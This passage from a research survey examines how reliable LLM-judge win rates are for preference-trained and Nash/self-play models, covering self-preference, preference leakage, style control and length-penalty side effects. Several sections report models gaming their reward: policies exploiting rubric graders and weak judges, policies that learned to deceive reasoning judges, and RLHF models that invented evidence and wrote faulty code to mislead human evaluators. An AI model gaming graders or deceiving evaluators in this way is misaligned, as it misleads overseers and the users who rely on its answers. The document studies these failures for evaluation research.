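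| Judge | Picked its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Most of the apparent bias disappears for the smaller Qwen models. The larger ones made fewer such errors, but self-preference accounts for a larger share of them. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance. So the early studies overstated self-preference, but a large judge such as GPT-4 Turbo may still have some.

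Labels can produce a similar bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated text, which removes writing style as a clue to authorship. Self-preference disappeared when the judge wasn't told who had made a selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score whether or not the label was true. AlpacaEval doesn't show its judge these labels, so any favoritism there has to come from the text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, which wouldn't require the judge to recognize the author.

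AlpacaEval 2.0's judge also wrote the baseline answers, so self-preference lowers the tested model's score before training. It can inflate the gain from training only if the model's answers become more like the judge's, which reduces the baseline's advantage.

### Preference leakage

Training on a model's output can produce that kind of resemblance. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

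Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For two models i and j, the leakage score is

excess(i) = [ W(i, i) − M ] / M, where M is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j)

leakage score = average of excess(i) and excess(j)

The score is a relative excess, not a difference in percentage points. If the two students are equally good and each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins, M is 50% and the leakage score is 24%, because 62 is 24% more than 50. The table averages the scores over the two benchmarks for students based on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original data sources.

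| Relation between the data source and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source is a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
| Same model, but the student learns only from its verdicts, through DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to ordinary self-play, in which the oracle compares answers but doesn't write them. For equally good students, 5.2% corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 61.8% when the student imitates the judge's answers. Training had only one stage, so repeated rounds might produce more leakage.

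SPPO should be even less exposed than that row suggests, because its oracle, PairRM, is not the evaluation judge. DNO falls between the first and last rows, because its policy learns from the judge's preferences, but the judge often prefers its own answer. No published leakage score measures this combination.

Leakage can occur even when the judge can't identify its student. When Li and colleagues asked the judges which answers came from their own students, the judges' accuracy was close to chance, although a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing their format cut it to 9.8%. Surface features explain a good part of the effect, although the rewriting model, Qwen3-8B, may have added its own features.

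The score depends heavily on which judges it compares. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was −0.1% with Mistral-7B and 1.7% with Qwen2.5-14B, even though each judge was again scoring a student trained on its own answers. Either these judges favor their students only slightly, or they share the same preferences, which the formula cancels out.

### GPT-4o in every role

In the independent test of DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, training and evaluation overlapped to an extreme degree because GPT-4o filled every role, from writing model answers to judging the benchmark. GPT-4o's answer was the winner in 23% to 67% of the newly selected training pairs, depending on the round and the model.

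Tsai and colleagues also trained with a different annotator (the model that rates candidate answers), using Llama 3.1 70B for the Llama policy and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral policy. GPT-4o remained the judge. The table shows the gains against GPT-4o over three rounds.

| Policy | Annotator | Raw gain | LC gain | Final length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 12.8 | 13.6 | 3,786 |
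| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 8.4 | 3,185 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7,506 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large 2 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 7,699 |

For the Llama policy, the new annotator cut the LC gain by 5.2 points, or more than a third, but the raw gain by only 0.8. The length correction therefore accounts for about 4.4 of the 5.2 points. As in other DNO results, the correction favored the version with longer answers, so part of the drop may come from the length regression rather than from a change in how strongly GPT-4o preferred the answers.

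If the drop is real, there are two possible explanations. Llama 3.1 70B may rate answers less accurately than GPT-4o, so the policy learned less. Or GPT-4o's ratings may have taught the policy features that GPT-4o also rewards as the judge, and changing the annotator removed that advantage. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured only GPT-4o's score, which both predict would fall.

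Tsai and colleagues didn't record where the model answers came from in the runs with the new annotators. If GPT-4o still wrote them, the policy could still have learned to imitate GPT-4o, so the remaining 8.4 points may also partly reflect affinity. If Llama 3.1 70B wrote them, the experiment changed the teacher's answers as well as the ratings.

The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 is weak evidence against lost affinity, since it suggests that the two models would treat each other's students similarly. But it comes from a later Llama model and from imitation of answers, not from ratings. The Mistral runs don't settle the question. With Mistral Large 2 as annotator, the LC gain against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 0.5 points larger than with GPT-4o.

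### A design that could separate the two

A better experiment would cross the annotators with the judges. Each trained policy would face GPT-4o and at least one judge from an unrelated family, with the same opponent. Let S(a, j) be the gain that judge j measures for the policy trained with annotator a. The affinity specific to GPT-4o is then

[ S(GPT-4o, GPT-4o) − S(Llama, GPT-4o) ] − [ S(GPT-4o, other judge) − S(Llama, other judge) ]

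If the unrelated judge also gave the GPT-4o-trained policy a 5.2-point lead, better ratings would be the likely explanation. If it gave no lead, the 5.2 points would reflect something only GPT-4o rewards. This part needs no new training, because another judge can score answers the policies have already written.

Other parts need new runs. The model answers and the number of training pairs should be the same for both annotators. Each combination also needs several runs, because similar runs in the study differed by as much as the effect being tested. Researchers could also flip some of GPT-4o's ratings at random until they agree with human labels only as often as Llama's do. Training a policy on those ratings would show how much a less accurate annotator hurts performance, although random errors may do less harm than systematic ones. Human raters would still be needed to detect a bias that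 all the judges share.

Munos and colleagues used part of this design for Nash-MD in 2023, training against one preference model and evaluating with another. Their best Nash-MD policy ranked first under both models. A policy trained to beat the self-play policy did badly against the other methods under the second model, and they suggest that it may have exploited the first model, which they call "preference hacking". Later studies have mostly varied the judge within one family. For example, the three judges in the MNPO comparison all came from OpenAI, so their agreement on the ranking could reflect a preference that OpenAI's models share.

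### Rankings that control for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models by a Bradley-Terry regression on users' votes. In August 2024 its operator, the research group LMSYS, added four style features to that regression, for answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) defines each feature as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, then normalized. A model's controlled score is its estimated strength after adjusting for these features. The method resembles AlpacaEval's length correction, but it estimates one set of style effects for all models.

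The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%, and the same advantage in lists raises it to 51%. For some models, the effect on rank was larger than one would expect from these coefficients.

| Model | Original rank | Length control | Markdown control | Both |
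|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for length alone would have missed most of the change for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini. The Markdown column overstates the separate effect of formatting because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. On difficult prompts, controlling for both length and formatting moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features.

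People cast these votes, so style bias isn't confined to language-model judges. How much of the effect to remove is debatable because the regression, like AlpacaEval's correction, can attribute effects of quality to style. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better.

*RSI Arena* (2026), where people vote on models that AI systems trained, illustrates the difficulty. Without style control, an NVIDIA model led one of these AI-trained models by 93 rating points, which on the usual scale means winning about 63% of the time. With style control, the two were level. But in a later round of direct comparisons, the NVIDIA model won 39 of 65 and lost 18. Users clearly preferred it, and the style-control regression alone can't show whether the other model's plainer answers would have served them just as well.

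Arena-Hard also allows for style control. In its standard form, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, in both orders and on a five-point scale. LMArena's documentation includes a separate style-controlled leaderboard, but the Arena-Hard scores for SPPO, INPO and MNPO are not style-controlled.

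There appears to be no published style-controlled score for any Nash or self-play model on Chatbot Arena or Arena-Hard. None of the 2024 rank changes that LMSYS lists involves such a model. A fair test would score the same model before and after training, since a single style-controlled score wouldn't show how much of the gain came from formatting.

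## If length bias is corrected during training, does the model exploit something else?

It can, although there is little direct evidence. In the clearest experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on factual questions. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a Nash method. Stronger judges reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it.

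AlpacaEval's length control only adjusts a score after training. The corrections in this section change what the model learns. RSPO and S-SPPO do too, but the corrections here target length directly.

### Correcting for length in iterative training

Three methods from 2024 add a length correction to iterative DPO. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* adds a length term to the loss from the second round on. The term, already proposed for ordinary DPO, reduces the influence of pairs in which the preferred response is longer.

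*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) changes which answers form a training pair. The policy judges seven of its own answers, giving each an average score out of five. The method treats answers near the top score as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner, then picks the longest of those near the bottom score as the loser, whereas the usual choice would be the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A parameter ρ sets how close to the top or bottom score an answer must be. If the best answer scores 4.8 and the worst 2.8, ρ = 0.1 means that any answer scoring at least 4.6 can be picked as the winner.

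Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, introduced DICE, which ranks answers by the reward that DPO training implies, minus a penalty:

corrected reward = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − α × length of y

Here π is the latest policy and π₀ is the previous one. In each round, DICE sets α so that winners and losers have about the same average length. First-round winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers without the penalty and 21 characters shorter with it.

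The table compares each approach with and without its correction. The self-rewarding rows come from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which used this simpler method as a baseline. The models in those rows start from the same round-three model and differ only in the fourth round.

| Method | AlpacaEval LC | Raw | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 |
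| Iterative DPO, length penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 |
| Self-rewarding, no length control | 34.7 | 36.1 | 2,063 |
| Self-rewarding, ρ = 0.1 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 2,005 |
| Self-rewarding, ρ = 0.3 | 35.8 | 32.0 | 1,806 |
| DICE, no penalty | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| DICE, fitted penalty | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| DICE, double the fitted penalty | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |

Moderate corrections raised the LC rate in all three cases, though the self-rewarding gain is within sampling error. DICE's fitted penalty also raised the raw rate, so the judge preferred the shorter answers even without length adjustment. Doubling that penalty removed most of the benefit.

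The corrected methods still raised LC rates well above those of their starting models, in one case with little extra length. Over three rounds, length-regularized DPO raised the LC rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 17.7% to 50.5%, while average length rose from 1,376 to 2,045 characters. The full Meta-Rewarding method, which also trains the model as a judge, raised the LC rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, with answers only 5% longer.

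These win rates can't show whether the policy started exploiting something else. One reason for concern is that length-regularized DPO's GSM8K accuracy fell by 7.3 points in round two, when the penalty began. But the training pairs also changed in that round, from ready-made answers to the policy's own, and the paper reports no math score for the version without a penalty.

### How removing one bias can increase another

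*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how correcting one bias can push training towards another. Developers estimate and test a correction on a fixed set of answers, but training then moves the policy towards different answers, where features correlated with length may still earn a reward.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this works. Suppose a reward model scores answers as

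0.6 × length + 0.4 × confidence + quality

with every feature in standard deviations, while people care only about quality. The correction deletes the length term. If the features follow a normal distribution in the starting policy's answers, training with a KL penalty of strength β shifts the average of each feature k by

shift in k = [ sum over j of (weight of j) × (correlation of j with k) ] / β

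Suppose that longer answers tend to be less confident because they contain more caveats, with a correlation of −0.5, and that β is 1. Before the correction, the reward for length partly offsets the reward for confidence, so confidence rises by only 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. After the correction, that offset is gone and confidence rises by 0.4, even though the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed.

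The table shows four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality, which are uncorrelated with each other in all four.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Rise in confidence, before → after correction | Rise in quality, before → after correction | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.82 → 1.00 | Success |
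| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.82 → 1.00 | Better answers, but also more confident |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 1.18 → 1.00 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 1.18 → 1.00 | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any test that applies them to one fixed set of answers must give the same result in every row, even though the training outcomes differ. More test answers or perfect human grades wouldn't help, because the rows differ in how features occur together in the answers the policy writes, and the fixed set contains no information about that. Lamparth and colleagues prove the general result with a similar set of four starting policies.

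Tests that only rank answers also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Removing a term can shrink the differences between rewards. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty, so it changes the trained policy.

To tell the four outcomes apart, researchers have to compare the answers that the policy writes after training with and without the correction. They need to measure real quality and other features the policy might exploit. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Even if these measurements show no exploitation, the policy may be exploiting a feature that nobody measured.

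AlpacaEval scores the trained policy's own answers, so it avoids the problem with fixed test sets. But it doesn't report changes in confidence or sycophancy, and its judge only approximates real quality. A higher LC rate could fit either of the first two rows, or the third if the judge also overrates confidence.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then tested the idea on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model from the Skywork series. For each answer, the training reward was

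reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They trained four models with different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. TriviaQA asks open-ended trivia questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Stated confidence is the average probability the model gives that its own TriviaQA answer is correct.

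| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17% and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. Checking only length and MMLU would not have revealed the problem.

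The loss of accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, but lies entirely below the interval without a penalty. Confidence rose by only four points. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model favored confidence among the new answers or whether the policy refused more questions. If the small rise in confidence was incidental, the result would count as overcorrection rather than substitution under their own scheme. They also tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

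A 2025 study that Lamparth and colleagues cite provides some support. It applied the same kind of penalty to three other models, and GPT-4's preference for the penalized model still declined late in training. The remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, but the study didn't measure refusals in a version without the penalty.

### Debiased reward models and published corrections

Developers can try to remove length bias from the reward model instead of penalizing length by a fixed amount. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published methods on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt.

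The first method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. With all AlpacaEval answers pooled, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to choose among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the five models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. In length-controlled comparisons, the answers chosen after the correction did worse than those chosen before it for two models, better for two and about the same for one.

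The second method removes a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and improved the choices made with four of them. This suggests that a correction works better when developers fit it to the kind of comparison it will be used for. These tests involved only selection, not policy training.

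Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five cases, real quality fell in at least one setting. They found two of these declines in their own re-tests. Another twelve papers reported better results from the trained policy, but not how its other features changed. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the policy improved. None of the papers measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. The survey therefore shows that testing is incomplete, but it doesn't show that most corrections fail.

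### What carries over to a Nash method?

The TriviaQA result comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model, so it isn't evidence about how often substitution happens in SPPO, INPO or DNO. The mechanism should still apply to them, because in a game with a KL penalty, an answer's win share replaces the reward. If the preference oracle favors both length and confidence, removing its preference for length leaves its preference for confidence. How the policy changes then depends on how these features occur together in its own answers, as in the table of four starting policies.

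The effect may be smaller in a game, where the cap on win shares limits the bonus for an extremely overconfident answer. But repeated rounds could make it larger, because a correction fitted to the first round's answers may no longer suit the third round's. Du and colleagues showed a similar problem with calibrated judges. DICE adjusts its penalty every round, but only to balance length.

Lamparth and colleagues extend their proof to DPO only for corrections that change the implied reward directly. They expect the same limit to apply to corrections in the loss or the training data, but they don't prove it. They also don't analyze games between policies.

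A length correction can also create a preference cycle. Suppose an oracle picks the better of two answers, but picks the shorter one if their quality differs by less than 0.3. Answers A, B and C have quality 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and A is the longest and C the shortest. The oracle prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair is close in quality, but it prefers A to C. If the oracle always gives these verdicts, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time, although A is the best. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from a reward model's scores avoids the cycle, because every answer still has a single score.

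### Rubrics and stronger graders

Instead of correcting a judge's overall verdict, researchers can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results.

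Their main measure is the exploitation rate, which is the weighted share of criteria that all three panel members reject among those the training grader newly accepts as met.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A stronger grader helped. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy graded by GPT-4o-mini during training peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy graded by GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

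Even accurate grading can't fix a rubric that leaves out part of what matters. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

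About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9% covered errors or unwanted content. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. A detailed rubric can therefore restore the incentive to add text, which a length correction is meant to remove. Mahmoud and colleagues warn that this evidence is correlational. Each configuration had only one run, and the panel members may share biases.

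Several newer papers try to detect or prevent this kind of exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known biases to a judge to identify when a policy starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria in each training step, so the policy can't keep optimizing the same list.

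To detect exploitation, *Rubric Dropout* looks for a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove this signal because it shifts every score by the same amount. That is true if the judge is equally generous to every answer, but a length bias has a larger effect on longer answers. If both judges favor length, their scores can rise together, so the gap may not widen even when the model is exploiting length.

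### Judges that reason before deciding

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before giving its verdict. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used these smaller judges to train three open models and scored the results with the reference judge.

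Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually exploited it. The policy's scores from the training judge kept rising while its scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored highly with both judges.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers didn't predict whether training against it would lead to exploitation. With rubrics from the reference judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with the reference judge. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Training against the non-reasoning judge still led to exploitation, while training against the reasoning judge produced high scores from the reference judge.

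One of the experiments closely resembles self-play, and it showed the same pattern. Each answer's reward was the share of the policy's other answers to the same prompt that it beat, much like SPPO's win share. The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against a reasoning judge also scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts in a newer version of Arena-Hard, with style control and GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

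When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these high-scoring policies had learned to deceive the judges. Agreement among the training judge, the reference judge and an outside benchmark therefore didn't prove that the answers were better, and style control didn't expose the problem. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unrelated judge would have detected the deception.

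The reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step and trained reasoning judges only by rewarding correct scores, policies exploited the judges in the usual way, and the reference judge's scores for those policies fell. Imitation may have made the judges more accurate, but it may also have given them the reference judge's weaknesses.

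## What do judge win rates show about alignment?

An AlpacaEval win rate records which answers a language model preferred. To treat it as evidence of alignment, one has to accept four claims in turn:

1. The evaluation judge prefers the trained model's answers.
2. People would prefer them too.
3. The answers are better for the people who asked.
4. The model is better aligned with what people intend.

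The papers on Nash and self-play methods test the first claim. The size of the gain depends on the judge, the opponent and the length correction, but trained models usually still beat their starting models when the judge changes. Evidence on the second claim is indirect, and the best evidence on the third and fourth comes from other kinds of training.

### From one judge to people

The usual support for the second claim is the 0.98 rank correlation that Dubois and colleagues found between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, across 38 models. It concerns the order of many different models, not one model's gain from training, and a judge can badly misplace a single model without lowering it much. The formula for a rank correlation across n models shows why:

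correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

A leaderboard can track human votes closely overall while badly overrating one model that has learned to exploit the judge. Suppose the judge puts 37 of 38 models in the right order but places the remaining one 13 ranks too high. That model adds 13² = 169 to the sum of squared rank differences, and the 13 models it overtakes add 1 each. The total is 182, which still gives a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

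The correlation also reflects the models available when it was measured, and it may weaken as developers optimize for features such as length. Self-play can weaken it even without training on AlpacaEval, if the oracle and the evaluation judge share a bias.

A more relevant correlation would be between models' gains as measured by the judge and their gains as measured by human raters, across many training runs. Nobody seems to have calculated this for Nash methods.

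Raters also often disagree with each other. Pan and colleagues studied MultiPref, a dataset where several people rate the same answers on separate criteria. They applied a cautious rule that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own scores, but in 28.8% when it used the average scores of other raters. Scores from a single other rater produced a similar increase, so averaging wasn't the cause. The raters disagreed about how well the answers met the criteria. Even when a win rate correctly predicts the average vote, many users can still get the answer they like less.

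### Have people judged a Nash method?

Nash-MD, DNO, SPPO and INPO appear to have no published human evaluations. The theory behind Nash-MD concerns the preferences of a randomly chosen person, but Munos and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large compare their 14 summarization models. The best Nash-MD model won 98.2% of comparisons with the supervised starting model, 59.8% with an RLHF model and 59.2% with plain self-play. They present these experiments to illustrate how to implement the method, not to prove that it is superior.

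A follow-up from an overlapping team, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of judge. The team studied an online version of IPO that trains on fresh answers from the current policy. They proved that its loss is lowest at the Nash equilibrium of the KL-regularized game, and that its average update points in the same direction as that of self-play. They then trained summarization models with 770 million parameters, using three random seeds per method, and had PaLM 2 compare each pair of runs on 2,000 prompts.

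Online IPO beat Nash-MD 62.1% of the time in the study by Calandriello and colleagues, whereas Nash-MD had beaten self-play in the earlier study by Munos and colleagues. Munos and colleagues suggest that tuning may explain some of the differences between the two studies. They used the same settings for all their Nash methods, while Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately. A change in tuning may therefore reverse which method wins when PaLM 2 is the judge, so it is hard to know which of these differences a human reader would notice.

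Nash methods for image generation have a similar gap. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains Stable Diffusion models on pairs of images chosen by five automatic scorers, and the same five scorers measure the improvement. On one set of prompts, the larger model's average win rate over the original was 77.0%, compared with 72.0% for online DPO. It won 85.0% of comparisons on the aesthetic score but only 45.8% on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The mean CLIP score barely changed, so the match probably didn't get much worse. But the high average win rate came from the other scorers.

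### When people approve of wrong answers

Even human preference would not settle the third claim, because people can prefer a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using ordinary RLHF with PPO and models of about 7 billion parameters. Their two tasks have known answers, so they could compare what evaluators approved with what was correct.

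In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

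Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. Two came from reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The third, used for programming, was given for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

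| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

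The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program got past the evaluator. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

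The middle row of the table is the most relevant to AlpacaEval because the reward model in that row learned from the same kind of votes that researchers use to validate the benchmark. Training on those votes raised approval by 9.4 points with almost no gain in correctness. A judge that reproduced Chatbot Arena votes perfectly could therefore still reward answers that are more convincing but no more correct.

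It is less clear how far this result applies to everyday prompts. Evaluators had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage and might have caught more errors with more time. Many AlpacaEval prompts ask for advice or creative writing, which have no answer key, and there a reader's preference is closer to being the right measure.

Later studies found the same problem when language models did the grading. Liu and colleagues' policies deceived their judges, and the self-play policies in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* made content errors that the judge missed.

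Testing a Nash method with human judges wouldn't need to be expensive. With 400 blind comparisons, a 55% preference for the trained model would be two standard errors above a tie. Wen and colleagues paid at most $3 per judgment on the question task, so 400 judgments at that rate would cost at most $1,200, a small fraction of the cost of one round of GPT-4 ratings for DNO. Checking facts would take longer than recording preferences, but a small sample would show whether the extra text in the trained model's answers is accurate.

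### Judge preferences and tests with known answers

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared judge scores with results on tests that have known answers. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two broad collections of such tests. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests that the Arena-Hard judge and Chatbot Arena users respond to something that LiveBench and HELM don't measure.

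Feuer and colleagues asked judges to rate answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their scores for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts, because each judge gave all its ratings in one reply and a general impression could have influenced every criterion. They also aren't evidence of a preference for formatting, because "style" meant varied language and a friendly tone, and the instructions discouraged needless lists.

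A second experiment changed the answers of one model and measured how much its score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A judge that takes off only 13% for a wrong central fact gives a policy little incentive to be accurate, although a single error affects less of an answer than a complete rewrite, and compression may have removed useful detail.

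Feuer and colleagues also measured what preference training changed. They took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned with supervision on different data, and trained them further with DPO on UltraFeedback, the source of SPPO's prompts. The table shows the change in points on each group of tests.

| Supervised data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
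| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Judge scores clearly improved in every case, while knowledge scores fell slightly. Changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error. Safety rose by five points for the Magpie model, which also had by far the largest judge gain, so judge scores and safety can rise together. The UltraChat safety result is doubtful because another table in the paper lists the trained model's score as 46.8 instead of 48.5, which would turn the small gain into a small loss.

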